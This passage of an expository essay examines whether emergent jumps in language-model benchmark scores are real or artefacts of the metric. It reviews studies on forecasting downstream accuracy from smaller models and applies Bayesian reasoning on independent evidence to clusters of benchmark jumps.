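The two studies from 2026 disagree about how much chance affects the timing of jumps. Wang and colleagues found that the same token's loss fell at about the same time in all three runs they compared, whereas Baherwani and colleagues found that timing varied widely. The difference may come from model size, which would fit the results of Fehlauer and colleagues, or from the tasks. Baherwani and colleagues tested a few specific skills, while Wang and colleagues followed tokens in ordinary text.

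### Several breaks at once in a small model

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, report simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures. They trained a 3.6-million-parameter network to predict Shakespeare one character at a time, using five seeds. At each stage they had it generate text and counted a word as correct if it appeared in the training text.

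Between steps 230 and 250, the average length of correct words began to rise rapidly from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. The variety of incorrect words peaked and then collapsed. Two statistics describing how evenly correct and incorrect words were spread through the text also changed sharply. Training loss showed no break. Hong and Hong argue that a metric artefact could not make so many independent measures change at once.

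The measures are far from independent, though. All of them describe the same generated text, and some are mathematically related. To measure how evenly words were spread, Hong and Hong divided the text into windows of 21 words and counted the correct and incorrect words in each. The two counts always add up to 21, so when one rises by 1, the other falls by 1.

One of their statistics is the variance of a count divided by its mean. It is 1 if words occur at random in the way a Poisson distribution describes, and lower if they are more evenly spaced. Suppose each word is correct with probability q, independently of the others. The number of correct words per window then has a mean of 21q and a variance of 21q(1 − q), which gives

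correct words: variance / mean = 1 − q

incorrect words: variance / mean = q

As q rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the figure for correct words falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and the figure for incorrect words rises from 0.1 to 0.9. A rising share of correct words is therefore enough to cause the swap that Hong and Hong interpret as a reorganisation of the model's language. Their other statistic, the distance of each count from a Poisson distribution, would also grow for correct words and shrink for incorrect ones. The brief reversal they saw during the change needs a further explanation, perhaps a temporary increase in errors.

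The way the text was generated may also have introduced a threshold. Hong and Hong say they normally had the model output its most probable character, so a small change in probabilities can change a whole word, even if every statistic calculated from the text is continuous. The mirage argument predicts smooth loss alongside abrupt changes in the output. The network probably did begin to spell whole words over a fairly short period, since all five runs changed at about the same time, but the several measures of that change amount to a single observation.

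## Whether to watch the sharp score or the smooth one

A company that wants a model to reconcile its accounts needs to know whether the books balance at the end, and a steadily improving log-probability is no help if they don't. A forecaster who wants to know whether next year's model will manage the job needs a smoother score such as log-probability, because today's exact-match score may be zero whether the model is close to succeeding or far from it.

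In replying to the mirage argument, Wei sides with the company. Wei argues that for many tasks an answer has value only if it is entirely right, and that any scheme for giving partial credit to wrong answers is arbitrary. A jump in exact match therefore matters, even if a smooth score was rising all along. Wei adds that researchers work to raise whatever a benchmark measures, so it should measure what people want from a model.

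### A sum, a program and a long task

Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 has no use for 37, but an engineer making a rough estimate may accept a sum within 1 percent of the right one. Numerical closeness is a natural basis for partial credit in the engineer's case, so partial credit stops being arbitrary once we know what the answer is for. Wei's objection works well against token edit distance, which ignores numerical closeness. It doesn't apply to log-probability, which gives no credit for wrong answers and only measures how likely the model is to produce the right one.

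That likelihood can matter to users even when it is low. If a model is right 2 percent of the time, a user who can check its answers has an 87 percent chance of finding at least one correct answer in 100 independent attempts, though the model is useless to someone who can't recognise a correct answer.

Programmers are often in this position because they can run a program against a set of tests. A program with a missing bracket may not run at all, which supports Wei's first premise. Partial credit is also a poor guide to how much work a program still needs. If two programs each pass nine tests out of ten, one may need a small fix and the other a complete redesign.

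But whether a model "can" write a working program depends on how many attempts the user allows. Researchers often report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts passes every test. Krajewski and colleagues fitted this formula to pass@k on HumanEval, where Q is the pass rate, C is training compute and the other letters are fitted constants:

ln(−ln Q) = ln A + α ln C + β ln k + δ ln C ln k

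The last term allows extra attempts to help some models more than others, and in the results, models with more training compute benefited most. The researchers fitted the formula to smaller models with up to 32 attempts. Its predictions for larger models and more attempts had an average relative error of about 8 percent. An attempt must still succeed exactly to count in this test, but the amount of training a model needs to reach a given pass rate depends on the number of attempts.

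Wei's case is strongest for long tasks in which every step must succeed. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculate how long a task a model can finish. Their calculation is the p^L formula with steps in place of tokens, and it assumes that the model never repairs a mistake. If p is the accuracy of each step, the chance of completing H steps is p^H. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s gives

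H = ln s / ln p

With s = 0.5, the formula gives these values:

| Steps completed with 50% success | Step accuracy needed | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | – |
| 2 | 70.7% | 20.7 points |
| 4 | 84.1% | 13.4 points |
| 8 | 91.7% | 7.6 points |
| 16 | 95.8% | 4.1 points |
| 32 | 97.9% | 2.1 points |
| 64 | 98.9% | 1.1 points |

The length of the task doubles in every row, while the gain in step accuracy shrinks towards zero. Someone watching only step accuracy would conclude that progress was ending. Here the graded score is the misleading one, at least as people usually plot it. On a logarithmic chart of the error rate, the later rows would be about evenly spaced, because the error rate roughly halves each time.

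In this calculation, success on a long task rises gradually. If step accuracy kept improving in this pattern, success on a 100-step task would be 1 percent in the row for 16 steps, 11 and 34 percent in the next two rows, and 58 percent after one more doubling. This agrees with the earlier finding that extra length delays a rise more than it sharpens it.

### Step accuracy that changes along the way

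Sinha and colleagues then tested how models behave on long tasks. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needed no planning and no outside knowledge.

All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant step accuracy of 99 percent, its chance would have stayed above 50 percent for about 69 turns.

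Accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because the models' own mistakes remained in their input. When the researchers put more wrong answers into a model's record of earlier turns, the model made more errors at turn 100. Larger models were more accurate after a long record of correct answers, but scaling did not remove the effect of past errors. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect. Success on the first step therefore doesn't reliably predict success on the whole task. A forecaster also needs to know how accuracy changes during the task and whether the model corrects its mistakes.

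In another test, reasoning models had to add up many numbers in a single turn. The researchers looked for the longest list each model could add correctly at least 80 percent of the time. In September 2025, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432. If errors were independent, these results would correspond to about one error in 9,750 steps for GPT-5 and one in 1,940 for Claude Sonnet 4. A test of 1,000 single steps would often find no errors in either model. An all-or-nothing score on long tasks can therefore distinguish models that look the same on short ones.

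In the blog essay *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, 2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts the calculation behind the mirage argument but denies that all emergent abilities are mirages. He compares a model to an athlete in training, whose chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises much more sharply than the height of the jump. But for many real tasks, nobody knows how to break the task into simpler steps until someone has solved it. Even with a precise forecast of a model's loss, we may then be unable to predict which tasks it will solve that a model with a tenth of the compute cannot.

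Barak and colleagues found an example when they trained networks on parity problems, which ask whether the number of 1s among certain digits is odd or even. Error and loss both dropped abruptly, but the network's weights on the relevant digits grew more gradually. Those weights provided a smooth measure of progress, but calculating it required knowing which digits were relevant, which is the solution to the problem.

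This objection is weaker when a correct answer is available, because a researcher can measure the answer's probability without knowing the steps. But many tasks have more than one good answer. For example, a model may give a low probability to a reference program and still write a different one that works.

### How a smooth score can forecast a sharp one

Wei agrees that a smooth score would be very valuable if it could forecast the sharp one, and asks whether researchers could use small models to predict a large model's loss and then convert that loss into an exact-match score. Several groups have since tried this two-step method. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, use these two equations, where L is a loss again and C is training compute:

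L = A / C^α + E

accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

In the first equation, loss falls towards a minimum, E, as compute grows. The second is an S-shaped curve that converts loss into accuracy. Its lowest value, b, is close to the score from guessing, and its highest value is a + b. The curve is steepest at L₀, and k sets how steep it is. k must be negative for accuracy to rise as loss falls. Researchers fit both equations to small models, use the first to predict the large model's loss, and put that loss into the second.

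The weak point is the S-shaped curve, because small models may show only its flat start. The two invented curves below fit the same two small models on a four-option test equally well:

| Loss | Curve with a maximum of 95% | Curve with a maximum of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (small model) | 26% | 26% |
| 1.2 (small model) | 33% | 33% |
| 1.0 (forecast) | 60% | 50% |
| 0.8 (forecast) | 87% | 58% |

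Even if we knew the next models would have losses of 1.0 and 0.8, their accuracy would still be very uncertain. The small models' results do not show where the curve will level off.

Companies have used such methods for important models. According to Krajewski and colleagues, Meta forecast benchmark scores for Llama 3 with the two-step method. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval from models trained with as little as a thousandth of its compute, but it forecast the average logarithm of the pass rate, which is a smooth score, on problems that smaller models could sometimes solve. OpenAI also noted that performance on individual problems could get worse with scale even though the average improved smoothly.

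### Why multiple-choice accuracy is hard to forecast

Multiple-choice grade depends on how a model divides the remaining probability among the wrong options, so forecasting the probability of the right one isn't enough. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, identify this as a significant reason multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast.

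The wrong options can also become more probable as a model improves. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.02, out of all the text it could write, and gives the best wrong option 0.01. A larger model has learned what plausible answers look like, and gives the correct answer 0.04 and the same wrong option 0.06. The probability of the correct answer doubles, but the grade falls from 1 to 0.

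Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues measured the effect in five model families on 12 benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between the score and training compute across the models in a family, where 1 means the score always rose with compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90 percent of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the correct answer. Only about 40 percent did when the score was the correct answer's share of the probability given to all the options. Accuracy followed compute even less closely.

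The Brier score varies smoothly with the probabilities, but it is still hard to forecast because it also depends on the probabilities given to the wrong options. Three of the researchers had earlier used this score to remove LaMDA's jumps, so a smooth score can remove a jump from a chart and still be hard to forecast.

These correlations are for single questions, but Krajewski and colleagues found a much closer relationship when they averaged over whole benchmarks. When they fitted an S-shaped curve, log-probability, loss and Brier score each explained more than 95 percent of the variation in accuracy. They fitted the curve to models they had already tested, so the good fit doesn't show that it could predict the accuracy of larger ones. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues also warn that averaging doesn't cancel the effect of the wrong options, because a shift in probability from one wrong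 option to another can change the grade on one question without an opposite change on another question.

### Finetuning small models to find the turning point

A benchmark on which every available model is guessing is the hardest case for a forecaster. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, looked for the pretraining loss at which scores would start to rise. They described the scores with a flat line followed by a sloping one:

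score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is pretraining loss, B is the score from guessing and A is the slope of the rise. The rise begins when L falls below E, so E is the number to forecast. Du and colleagues used a similar rule for their loss thresholds.

The method relies on finetuning, which means further training on examples of one task. Snell and colleagues found that finetuned models began to improve on a task at a higher loss than models that only saw a few examples in the prompt. More finetuning examples moved the turning point towards still weaker models. The researchers could therefore observe turning points in small models and estimate where the turning point would be with almost no finetuning. They used this formula, where D is the number of examples and k, α and C are fitted constants:

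E(D) = k × (ln D)^α + C

To get the forecast, they set D to the number of examples in the ordinary prompt.

They fitted the formula to saved copies of a 3-billion-parameter model and compared the forecast with results from models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. The tasks were MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and CoLA (grammar). On all four, the forecast was within 0.1 of the true turning point in pretraining loss. A margin of 0.1 is larger than the difference in loss between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on OpenAI's main test set, which was about 0.08, although losses on different texts aren't strictly comparable.

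The researchers then removed the best of the small models to see how early a forecast could succeed. On MMLU, the first model to do better than guessing had used 4.3 times as much compute as the best model that the forecast required. The figure was 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on CoLA and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA. The GSM8K result is less certain, because a forecast from slightly better models narrowly failed. An eightfold increase in compute, like those between PaLM models, would exceed all of these ranges.

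Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for APPS, a hard programming benchmark on which the largest Llama 2 model solved only 0.16 percent of problems. They estimated that a Llama 2 model would start to improve at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. They couldn't test this because the largest Llama 2 model had 70 billion. The method also can't forecast how high the score will go, only where improvement starts.

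### Forecasts on many benchmarks

For most benchmarks, accuracy does not follow loss in a simple way. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling, and checked whether accuracy on each followed a simple exponential function of loss. Only 18 tasks, or 39 percent, improved smoothly and predictably. On the other 28, scores were noisy, showed no trend, got worse with scale, changed direction, or stayed flat and then rose suddenly.

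The choice of text for measuring loss also changed the results. Models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, followed the same curve on the reading benchmark HellaSwag when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured it on computer code instead, the C4 models seemed much better at HellaSwag for a given loss. On another reading benchmark, CoQA, switching from C4 to code reversed which collection looked better.

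Krajewski and colleagues avoided this choice with a formula that predicts accuracy directly from training compute. They trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters and compared the formula with two versions of the two-step method. On models larger than those used for fitting, the average relative error was about 2 percent for the direct formula and 6 to 7 percent for the two-step versions. The two-step method can compound errors, because an error in the predicted loss carries over into the predicted accuracy.

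The direct method was less accurate on some harder tests. Its forecasts for GSM8K were off by an average of 5.6 percentage points, and its relative error on the programming benchmark LBPP was 13 percent. More importantly, Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula only to models that scored at least 5 points above guessing, because lower scores were too noisy. Their results show that accuracy is often predictable once it has started to rise, but they don't show that the start of the rise can be predicted. The maths and code scores of models trained on C4 alone stayed at the level of guessing, so more compute would not have been enough without suitable data.

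Magnusson and colleagues asked the easier question of which of two training datasets would produce the better large model. They trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets, with sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. Ranking the datasets by the accuracy of models with 150 million parameters correctly identified the better dataset at 1 billion parameters for about 80 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. None of the eight scaling-law methods they tried, most of them versions of the two-step method, gave better decisions for the same compute.

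Smooth scores helped most when the models were small. On the programming benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP, small models' accuracy was almost useless for choosing between datasets, but choosing by the probability of the correct answer gave the better dataset about 80 percent of the time. Using that probability did not help on two maths benchmarks. In the last tenfold increase in compute before the target size, accuracy generally became the better guide, and the probability of the correct answer sometimes became less reliable.

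### Measuring agreement with an expert's solution

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) scores models on a full worked solution instead of only the final answer. The model sees an expert's solution, written in these experiments by another language model, one token at a time and is scored on how well it predicts each next token. One measure is how often the expert's token is among the model's five most probable ones. Each token gets an all-or-nothing grade, but the average over hundreds of tokens changes gradually.

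The researchers combined 80 such measures to rank 18 models on six hard reasoning benchmarks. They used scores from some benchmarks to learn which measures to trust, then tested the combination on benchmarks they had left out. Its average rank correlation with the true order was 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match. Loss on ordinary web text reached 0.36, and the best single measure, chosen in the same way, reached 0.54. Most of the advantage over loss therefore depended on having sharp scores from other benchmarks to learn from.

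They also forecast accuracy over a single training run of a 7-billion-parameter model. Using saved copies from the first 80,000 training steps, they predicted its scores on ten multiple-choice benchmarks at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into training. The typical error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from loss and 5.5 for one from compute. On HellaSwag, the error was 0.3 points against 9.4 for the loss forecast, but the loss forecast was more accurate on an easier version of the ARC science test, with an error of 0.1 points against 4.9.

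A worked solution partly answers Barak's objection, because it supplies steps a forecaster might not know. The method therefore requires a useful solution that a person or another model has already written. Patel and colleagues have not tested it on tasks where a model acts over many steps, such as using software, and their forecasts over the training run did not include hard reasoning benchmarks.

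### Why the studies disagree

The studies seem to disagree about whether benchmark scores are predictable partly because they forecast different things:

| Study | What it forecasts | Starting point | How far ahead, in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snell and colleagues | Where scores leave the level of guessing | Models that are still guessing | 1.9 to 4.3 times |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Benchmark accuracy | Models at least 5 points above guessing | Up to 6.7 times |
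| Patel and colleagues | Accuracy later in one training run | Early copies of the same model | About 18 times |
| Magnusson and colleagues | Which of two datasets is better | Much smaller models | About 10,000 times, on some benchmarks |

The longest-range result is for the easiest task, predicting which of two datasets will score higher. A method can rank them correctly even if its estimates of both scores are far off, and it doesn't have to predict when either score will rise.

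The choice of tasks and curves also matters. Lourie, Hu and Cho included many less familiar tasks, while Krajewski and colleagues chose 12 popular benchmarks. Lourie, Hu and Cho also counted a task as predictable only if its scores fitted a simple exponential curve, so they classed a flat start followed by a steep rise as irregular. The formula used by Krajewski and colleagues can bend into an S shape and might fit some of those tasks, but it would not fit scores that are mostly noise or that get worse with scale.

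Testing only models with similar losses can hide a trend. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, scores showed no trend among the models from *DataDecide*, whose losses were fairly similar, but showed one in another set of models with a wider range of losses. Small changes to a test can also affect the trend. CommonsenseQA scores improved smoothly in one study but not in another that offered fewer answer choices.

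Poorly tuned small models may explain further failures. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) varied training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each update. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size, they could not see a reliable scaling law for loss. The law became visible with 64 combinations and accurate with 256. Larger models were easier to tune, as about 8 percent of combinations came close to the best possible loss at 4 million parameters, compared with about 28 percent at 134 million. A forecaster who tries only a few combinations may therefore mistake badly trained small models for evidence that scaling is unpredictable.

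Better tuning would mainly improve the forecast of loss. Lourie, Cho and colleagues cite evidence that models with equal loss have equal abilities if they were trained on the same data, even when nobody can predict those abilities. This also helps explain why ranking by loss worked so badly for the 18 models Patel and colleagues tested, which came from six families with different training.

### What each score can warn of, and when

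Exact match and accuracy don't show whether a rise is coming while every model is still guessing. The probability of a correct answer, or agreement with an expert's solution, can show that models are making progress and which training data helps most, but neither has reliably predicted when accuracy will rise. A flat smooth score doesn't rule out a coming rise, because some smooth scores stay flat until accuracy starts to improve. Snell and colleagues saw this on MMLU and CommonsenseQA even with the probability of the correct answer.

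Once accuracy is clearly above guessing, it is often a better basis for a forecast than the smooth score, at least when compute grows less than tenfold. It also measures more directly whether the model is good enough for a user's purpose. When models score nearly perfectly on single steps, their success rates on long tasks show differences that a short test would miss.

The hardest decision comes before the score starts to rise. Suppose a developer plans to train a model with ten times the compute of its current one and worries that the new model will be able to write working malware. If the current model always fails the test, finetuning can't give a warning far enough ahead, because its best result covered only a 4.3-fold increase in compute. The developer could instead save copies of the new model during training and repeat the forecast with each one, so that the remaining increase in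 compute stays within the range where the method has worked.

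## When several jumps confirm one another

Suppose the developer trains the larger model, and five benchmarks jump at once, including the malware test. A reader might draw any of four conclusions: that the scores really rose, that the model has reached a useful or dangerous level, that its underlying ability changed abruptly, or that nobody can foresee the next jump. A shared scoring rule barely weakens the case for the first two conclusions, but it badly weakens the case for the last two.

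### What a cluster of jumps might confirm

The main reason to doubt that a score really rose is that the model may have been lucky with the questions. Each test has its own questions, so luck on one test is mostly independent of luck on another. If a guessing model gets a high score on one small test about once in 100 attempts, it gets high scores on both of two such tests only about once in 10,000. When luck is the concern, several jumps therefore confirm one another, even if all the tests use the same metric.

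A shared metric also matters little if the question is whether the model has reached a certain level. If five tests each require a working program and the model usually writes one, the developer has good reason to think it can write programs, however gradually it learned to. The common cause to worry about here is a leak of test questions into the training data. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) warns that training sets drawn from the whole internet may contain the tests, so nobody can tell whether a model learned the underlying function or memorized the answers. A leak could raise scores on five public benchmarks even if the model can't solve new problems.

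The claim of abrupt change is easier to doubt. Exact match can produce a steep curve whether the error rate per token fell steadily or suddenly, so five steep curves under exact match may be little better evidence of an abrupt change than one.

Wei and colleagues asked whether further scaling might bring more emergent abilities. Repeated failures to predict jumps are also weaker evidence that nobody can foresee the next one when those failures share a cause. If a forecaster missed five jumps by extending a flat exact-match score each time, the misses share one cause and tell us little about forecasts from log-probability.

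### Conditional independence

Let H be the hypothesis that the model's underlying ability changed abruptly, and let J₁ and J₂ be jumps on two benchmarks. The jumps are conditionally independent if both of these equations hold:

P(J₁ and J₂ | H) = P(J₁ | H) × P(J₂ | H)

P(J₁ and J₂ | not H) = P(J₁ | not H) × P(J₂ | not H)

The vertical bar means "given". In words, once we know whether the ability changed abruptly, learning of one jump gives us no further information about the other. When we don't know, the jumps can still be correlated, and they should be if both are evidence of the same change.

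*Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon, 2017) shows why the condition matters. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is its probability if H is true divided by its probability if H is false. The odds of H are the probability of H divided by the probability of not H, and multiplying them by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds. If two pieces of evidence are conditionally independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so two jumps with a ratio of 3 each have a joint ratio of 9.

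The second equation does not hold when benchmarks share a scoring rule. If the ability did not change abruptly, a jump on one benchmark suggests that something in the measurement is making curves steep, so a jump on the next benchmark is more likely.

Biologists have made this mistake with microscopes. In the 1950s and 1960s, they reported a new structure inside bacteria, the mesosome, which they had seen with both light and electron microscopes. Most scientists now think mesosomes were artefacts. Stegenga and Menon attribute the agreement between the two kinds of microscope to a shared technique for preparing the samples, which changing microscopes could not correct.

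A shared step can also weaken the evidence for something true. In 1944, Avery, MacLeod and McCarty used six kinds of test to argue that DNA passes traits between bacteria. The tests included chemical analysis, enzymes and ultraviolet absorption, but all relied on the same method of purifying the substance. Critics replied that up to 5 percent protein could have escaped detection and caused the effect. Biologists now accept the DNA hypothesis, although the critics were right that the six results were not independent. Similarly, showing that five benchmarks share a metric weakens the evidence for an abrupt change but doesn't rule one out.

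### Five jumps in numbers

The probabilities in this example are invented. Before seeing any results, the developer gives an abrupt real change a probability of 0.2. If the change happened, each benchmark jumps with probability 0.9, independently of the others. If it did not, there is a 0.25 chance that shared measurement conditions, such as a common metric, make each benchmark jump with probability 0.9. Otherwise, each jumps with probability 0.1.

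Without a real change, the probability of a jump on any one benchmark is therefore

0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3

The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.3 = 3. The prior odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so one jump raises them to 0.75, a probability of 0.43.

If the developer treats five jumps as independent, the ratio becomes 3⁵ = 243 and the probability rises to 0.98. The correct calculation compares the probabilities of all five jumps together:

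with a real change: 0.9⁵ = 0.59

without one: 0.25 × 0.9⁵ + 0.75 × 0.1⁵ = 0.148

The ratio is just under 4, so the odds are almost exactly 1 and the probability is 0.50. More jumps can't raise the probability further. Many jumps are always at least 0.25 times as likely without a real change as with one, so the ratio can't exceed 1/0.25 = 4.

The evidence can also be added one jump at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Immediate Consequences of the Independent Evidence Conditions* gives the general rule, which is to multiply together the probability of each result given all the earlier ones. This works whether or not the results are independent.

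| Jumps so far | Chance of the latest jump without a real change, given the earlier ones | Its likelihood ratio | Probability of a real change | Probability if treated as independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 3.00 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 1.29 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

The second jump still helps a little because it makes an isolated fluke unlikely. That leaves two serious explanations, a real change and a shared measurement effect, and adding another benchmark of the same kind can't help us distinguish between them.

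A different kind of indicator, such as a smooth score, can raise the probability further. Suppose a smooth score would jump with a probability of 0.7 after a real change and 0.05 otherwise, regardless of what the five benchmarks did. A jump would then have a likelihood ratio of 14 and raise the probability of a real change from 0.50 to 0.93. If the smooth score doesn't jump, the probability falls to 0.24, barely above the developer's starting probability.

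### Which numbers drive the result

Changing one number at a time shows how much the result after five jumps depends on each:

| Change to the example | Probability of a real change after five jumps |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Chance of shared measurement conditions is 0.05 instead of 0.25 | 0.83 |
| Chance of shared measurement conditions is 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Prior probability of a real change is 0.05 instead of 0.2 | 0.17 |
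| Prior probability of a real change is 0.5 | 0.80 |
| A real change makes each benchmark jump with a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.9 | 0.12 |
| Shared conditions make each benchmark jump with a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.9 | 0.88 |
| Benchmarks jump with a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.1 when neither cause is present | 0.50 |

The result depends heavily on the prior and the chance of shared conditions, but very little on the rate of isolated flukes. The limit of 4 also depends on assuming that both causes are equally likely to make a benchmark jump. If a real change would lift only some benchmarks but a shared metric would lift nearly all of them, five jumps out of five are evidence against a real change.

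The example assumes that the developer tested only five benchmarks. If the developer tested ten and five stayed flat, the flat scores exactly cancel the jumps, and the probability returns to 0.2. A list of benchmarks that jumped is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which others were tested and stayed flat.

The smooth score's ratio of 14 depends mostly on the 0.05 chance that the score would jump without a real change. If there was no real change, five earlier jumps make it almost certain that shared measurement conditions are present, so the 0.05 must be the chance of a jump under those conditions. A log-probability calculated from the same few models could bend simply because the models are far apart in size. If that would happen 30 percent of the time, the ratio falls to 2.3 and the probability of a real change rises only to 0.70.

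Zhao offers a similar rule for choosing internal measures of a network. A statistic that separates two modes of behaviour is most convincing when it isn't the metric being explained. If only test accuracy changes, the transition may be an artifact of the benchmark. Zhao's example of a better measure comes from networks that learn modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. Before test accuracy jumps, the networks' internal features line up with the wave patterns that solve the problem.

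### Does more varied evidence always confirm more?

The variety-of-evidence thesis in philosophy holds that, other things being equal, more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly. On this view, a different kind of indicator is worth more than another of the same kind. Landes (2021) cites Keynes, Carnap and Hempel among the thesis's classical defenders. The difficulty is defining variety.

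Fitelson's *A Bayesian Account of Independent Evidence with Applications* (2001) defines two results as independent regarding a hypothesis if each supports it to the same degree whether or not we already know the other. In the example, the smooth score passes this test because it multiplies the odds by 14 either way. The jumps fail it because a jump multiplies the odds by 3 on its own but by only 1.29 after another jump. Conditional independence guarantees independence in Fitelson's sense.

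Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018), objects that good scientific evidence often fails Fitelson's test. In 1827, the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water, then saw the same motion in pollen from other plants and in powdered minerals. The more kinds of pollen he had tried, the less evidence another kind could add, so these experiments were not independent in Fitelson's sense. Yet physicists later cited them as varied evidence that the motion comes from invisible movements in the liquid. Fitelson's definition is therefore too strict as an account of varied evidence in science, but it remains useful for detecting double counting, which is the danger with benchmarks.

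Bovens and Hartmann argued against the thesis itself in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). In their model, a reliable instrument always gives the correct reading, while an unreliable one gives a positive reading at random with a fixed probability. Suppose each instrument has a 10 percent chance of being reliable, an unreliable one gives a positive reading 10 percent of the time, and the hypothesis starts with a probability of 20 percent. One positive reading raises that probability to 35 percent. Two positive readings from separate instruments raise it to 53 percent, but two from the same instrument raise it to 75 percent. An unreliable instrument would rarely give two positive readings in a row, so getting two suggests that the instrument is reliable.

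Claveau (2013), in *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis*, replies that faults in science are usually systematic. Calculating a correlation twice from the same misleading data gives the same misleading answer. In 2011, the OPERA experiment measured neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. Claveau argues that repeating the experiment with identical equipment would have impressed nobody, because a hidden fault would have recurred. The ICARUS experiment used the same neutrino beam but a different detector, so it could expose a fault in OPERA's detector but not one in the beam.

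With systematic faults, a second reading from the same instrument adds nothing, and the probability in the example stays at 0.35, so separate instruments always confirm more than repeated readings from one. Exact match is closer to this case than to Bovens and Hartmann's, since it scores a nearly correct answer the same way every time. Bovens and Hartmann's model suits small test sets better. If an AI model does well on 32 questions and then on 32 new ones, the agreement suggests that the first score wasn't luck.

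Claveau also considered sources that share only some of their faults, and found that more independence can sometimes lower the probability of the hypothesis. This happens only if each source has less than an 18 percent chance of being reliable. But the formulas can break down there. Claveau gives a source three possible states: reliable, biased towards positive reports, or biased towards negative ones. If a source is in some state with probability x, the probability that both sources are in that state is

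x^(1 + d)

where d runs from 0 for fully shared faults to 1 for fully separate ones. Suppose a source has a 1 percent chance of being reliable and, if it isn't, a 75 percent chance of a positive bias. With d = 0.5, the formulas then give a probability of about −0.6 percent that the first source is reliable and the second has a positive bias. Negative probabilities are impossible, so this exception comes from the way Claveau measures partial independence. In a later paper with Grenier (2019), Claveau reports further exceptions and calls the thesis at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb".

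Stegenga and Menon show that using different methods isn't enough either. In their example, half the suspects in a murder are from La Jolla. Of these, 60 percent have blond hair and 60 percent have type A blood, while both figures are 40 percent for the other suspects. Finding either blond hair or type A blood at the scene therefore makes it more likely that the murderer is from La Jolla. But only 20 percent of the La Jolla suspects have both, compared with 40 percent of the others, so finding both lowers the probability from one half to one third. Jumps in benchmark scores could combine in the same way. If a real advance tends to raise either maths or translation scores but rarely both, while a change in how models format their answers raises both, then each jump alone is evidence for an advance, but the two together are evidence against it.

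### Ruling out rival explanations

Schupbach's account of varied evidence relies on eliminating rival hypotheses instead of on independence. A new test counts as varied evidence if the favoured hypothesis would explain a positive result well and some surviving rival would explain a negative one well. After Brown's first experiment, the motion he saw could still have been peculiar to one plant's pollen. Tests with other pollens ruled that out, and tests with minerals ruled out a vital force in living matter. The experiments could be alike in almost every other way and still count as varied evidence.

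Schupbach measures how well a hypothesis H explains a result E with this formula:

[P(H | E) − P(H | not E)] / [P(H | E) + P(H | not E)]

The value runs from −1 to 1. After the five jumps in the example, the value for how well a real change explains a sixth jump is almost exactly 0, because the sixth jump is just as likely without a real change. For the smooth score, the value is 0.59 for how well a real change explains a jump and 0.84 for how well the rival explains no jump. Schupbach's formal conditions require both values to be close to 1, so even a good smooth score doesn't meet them. Most real tests won't either, so the account is more useful for choosing a test than for calculating how much it proves.

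Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts Schupbach's account for experiments like Brown's but doubts that it works for many cases in which scientists compare models. If several models of an epidemic all predict that a treatment will end it, the fact that the treatment works can't by itself explain the agreement. We also have to assume that the models are adequate for the question. Harris compares this to weighing yourself, where the reading depends both on your weight and on the scale working properly.

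The same problem arises when benchmark scores are used to judge practical skill. A model's skill at bookkeeping explains high scores on five benchmarks only if those benchmarks test bookkeeping adequately. Ruling out the metric as the cause of a jump doesn't show that they do. Schupbach's approach is therefore better suited to showing that a change was abrupt than to showing that a model is ready for a particular job.

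### Four checks, from cheapest to most expensive

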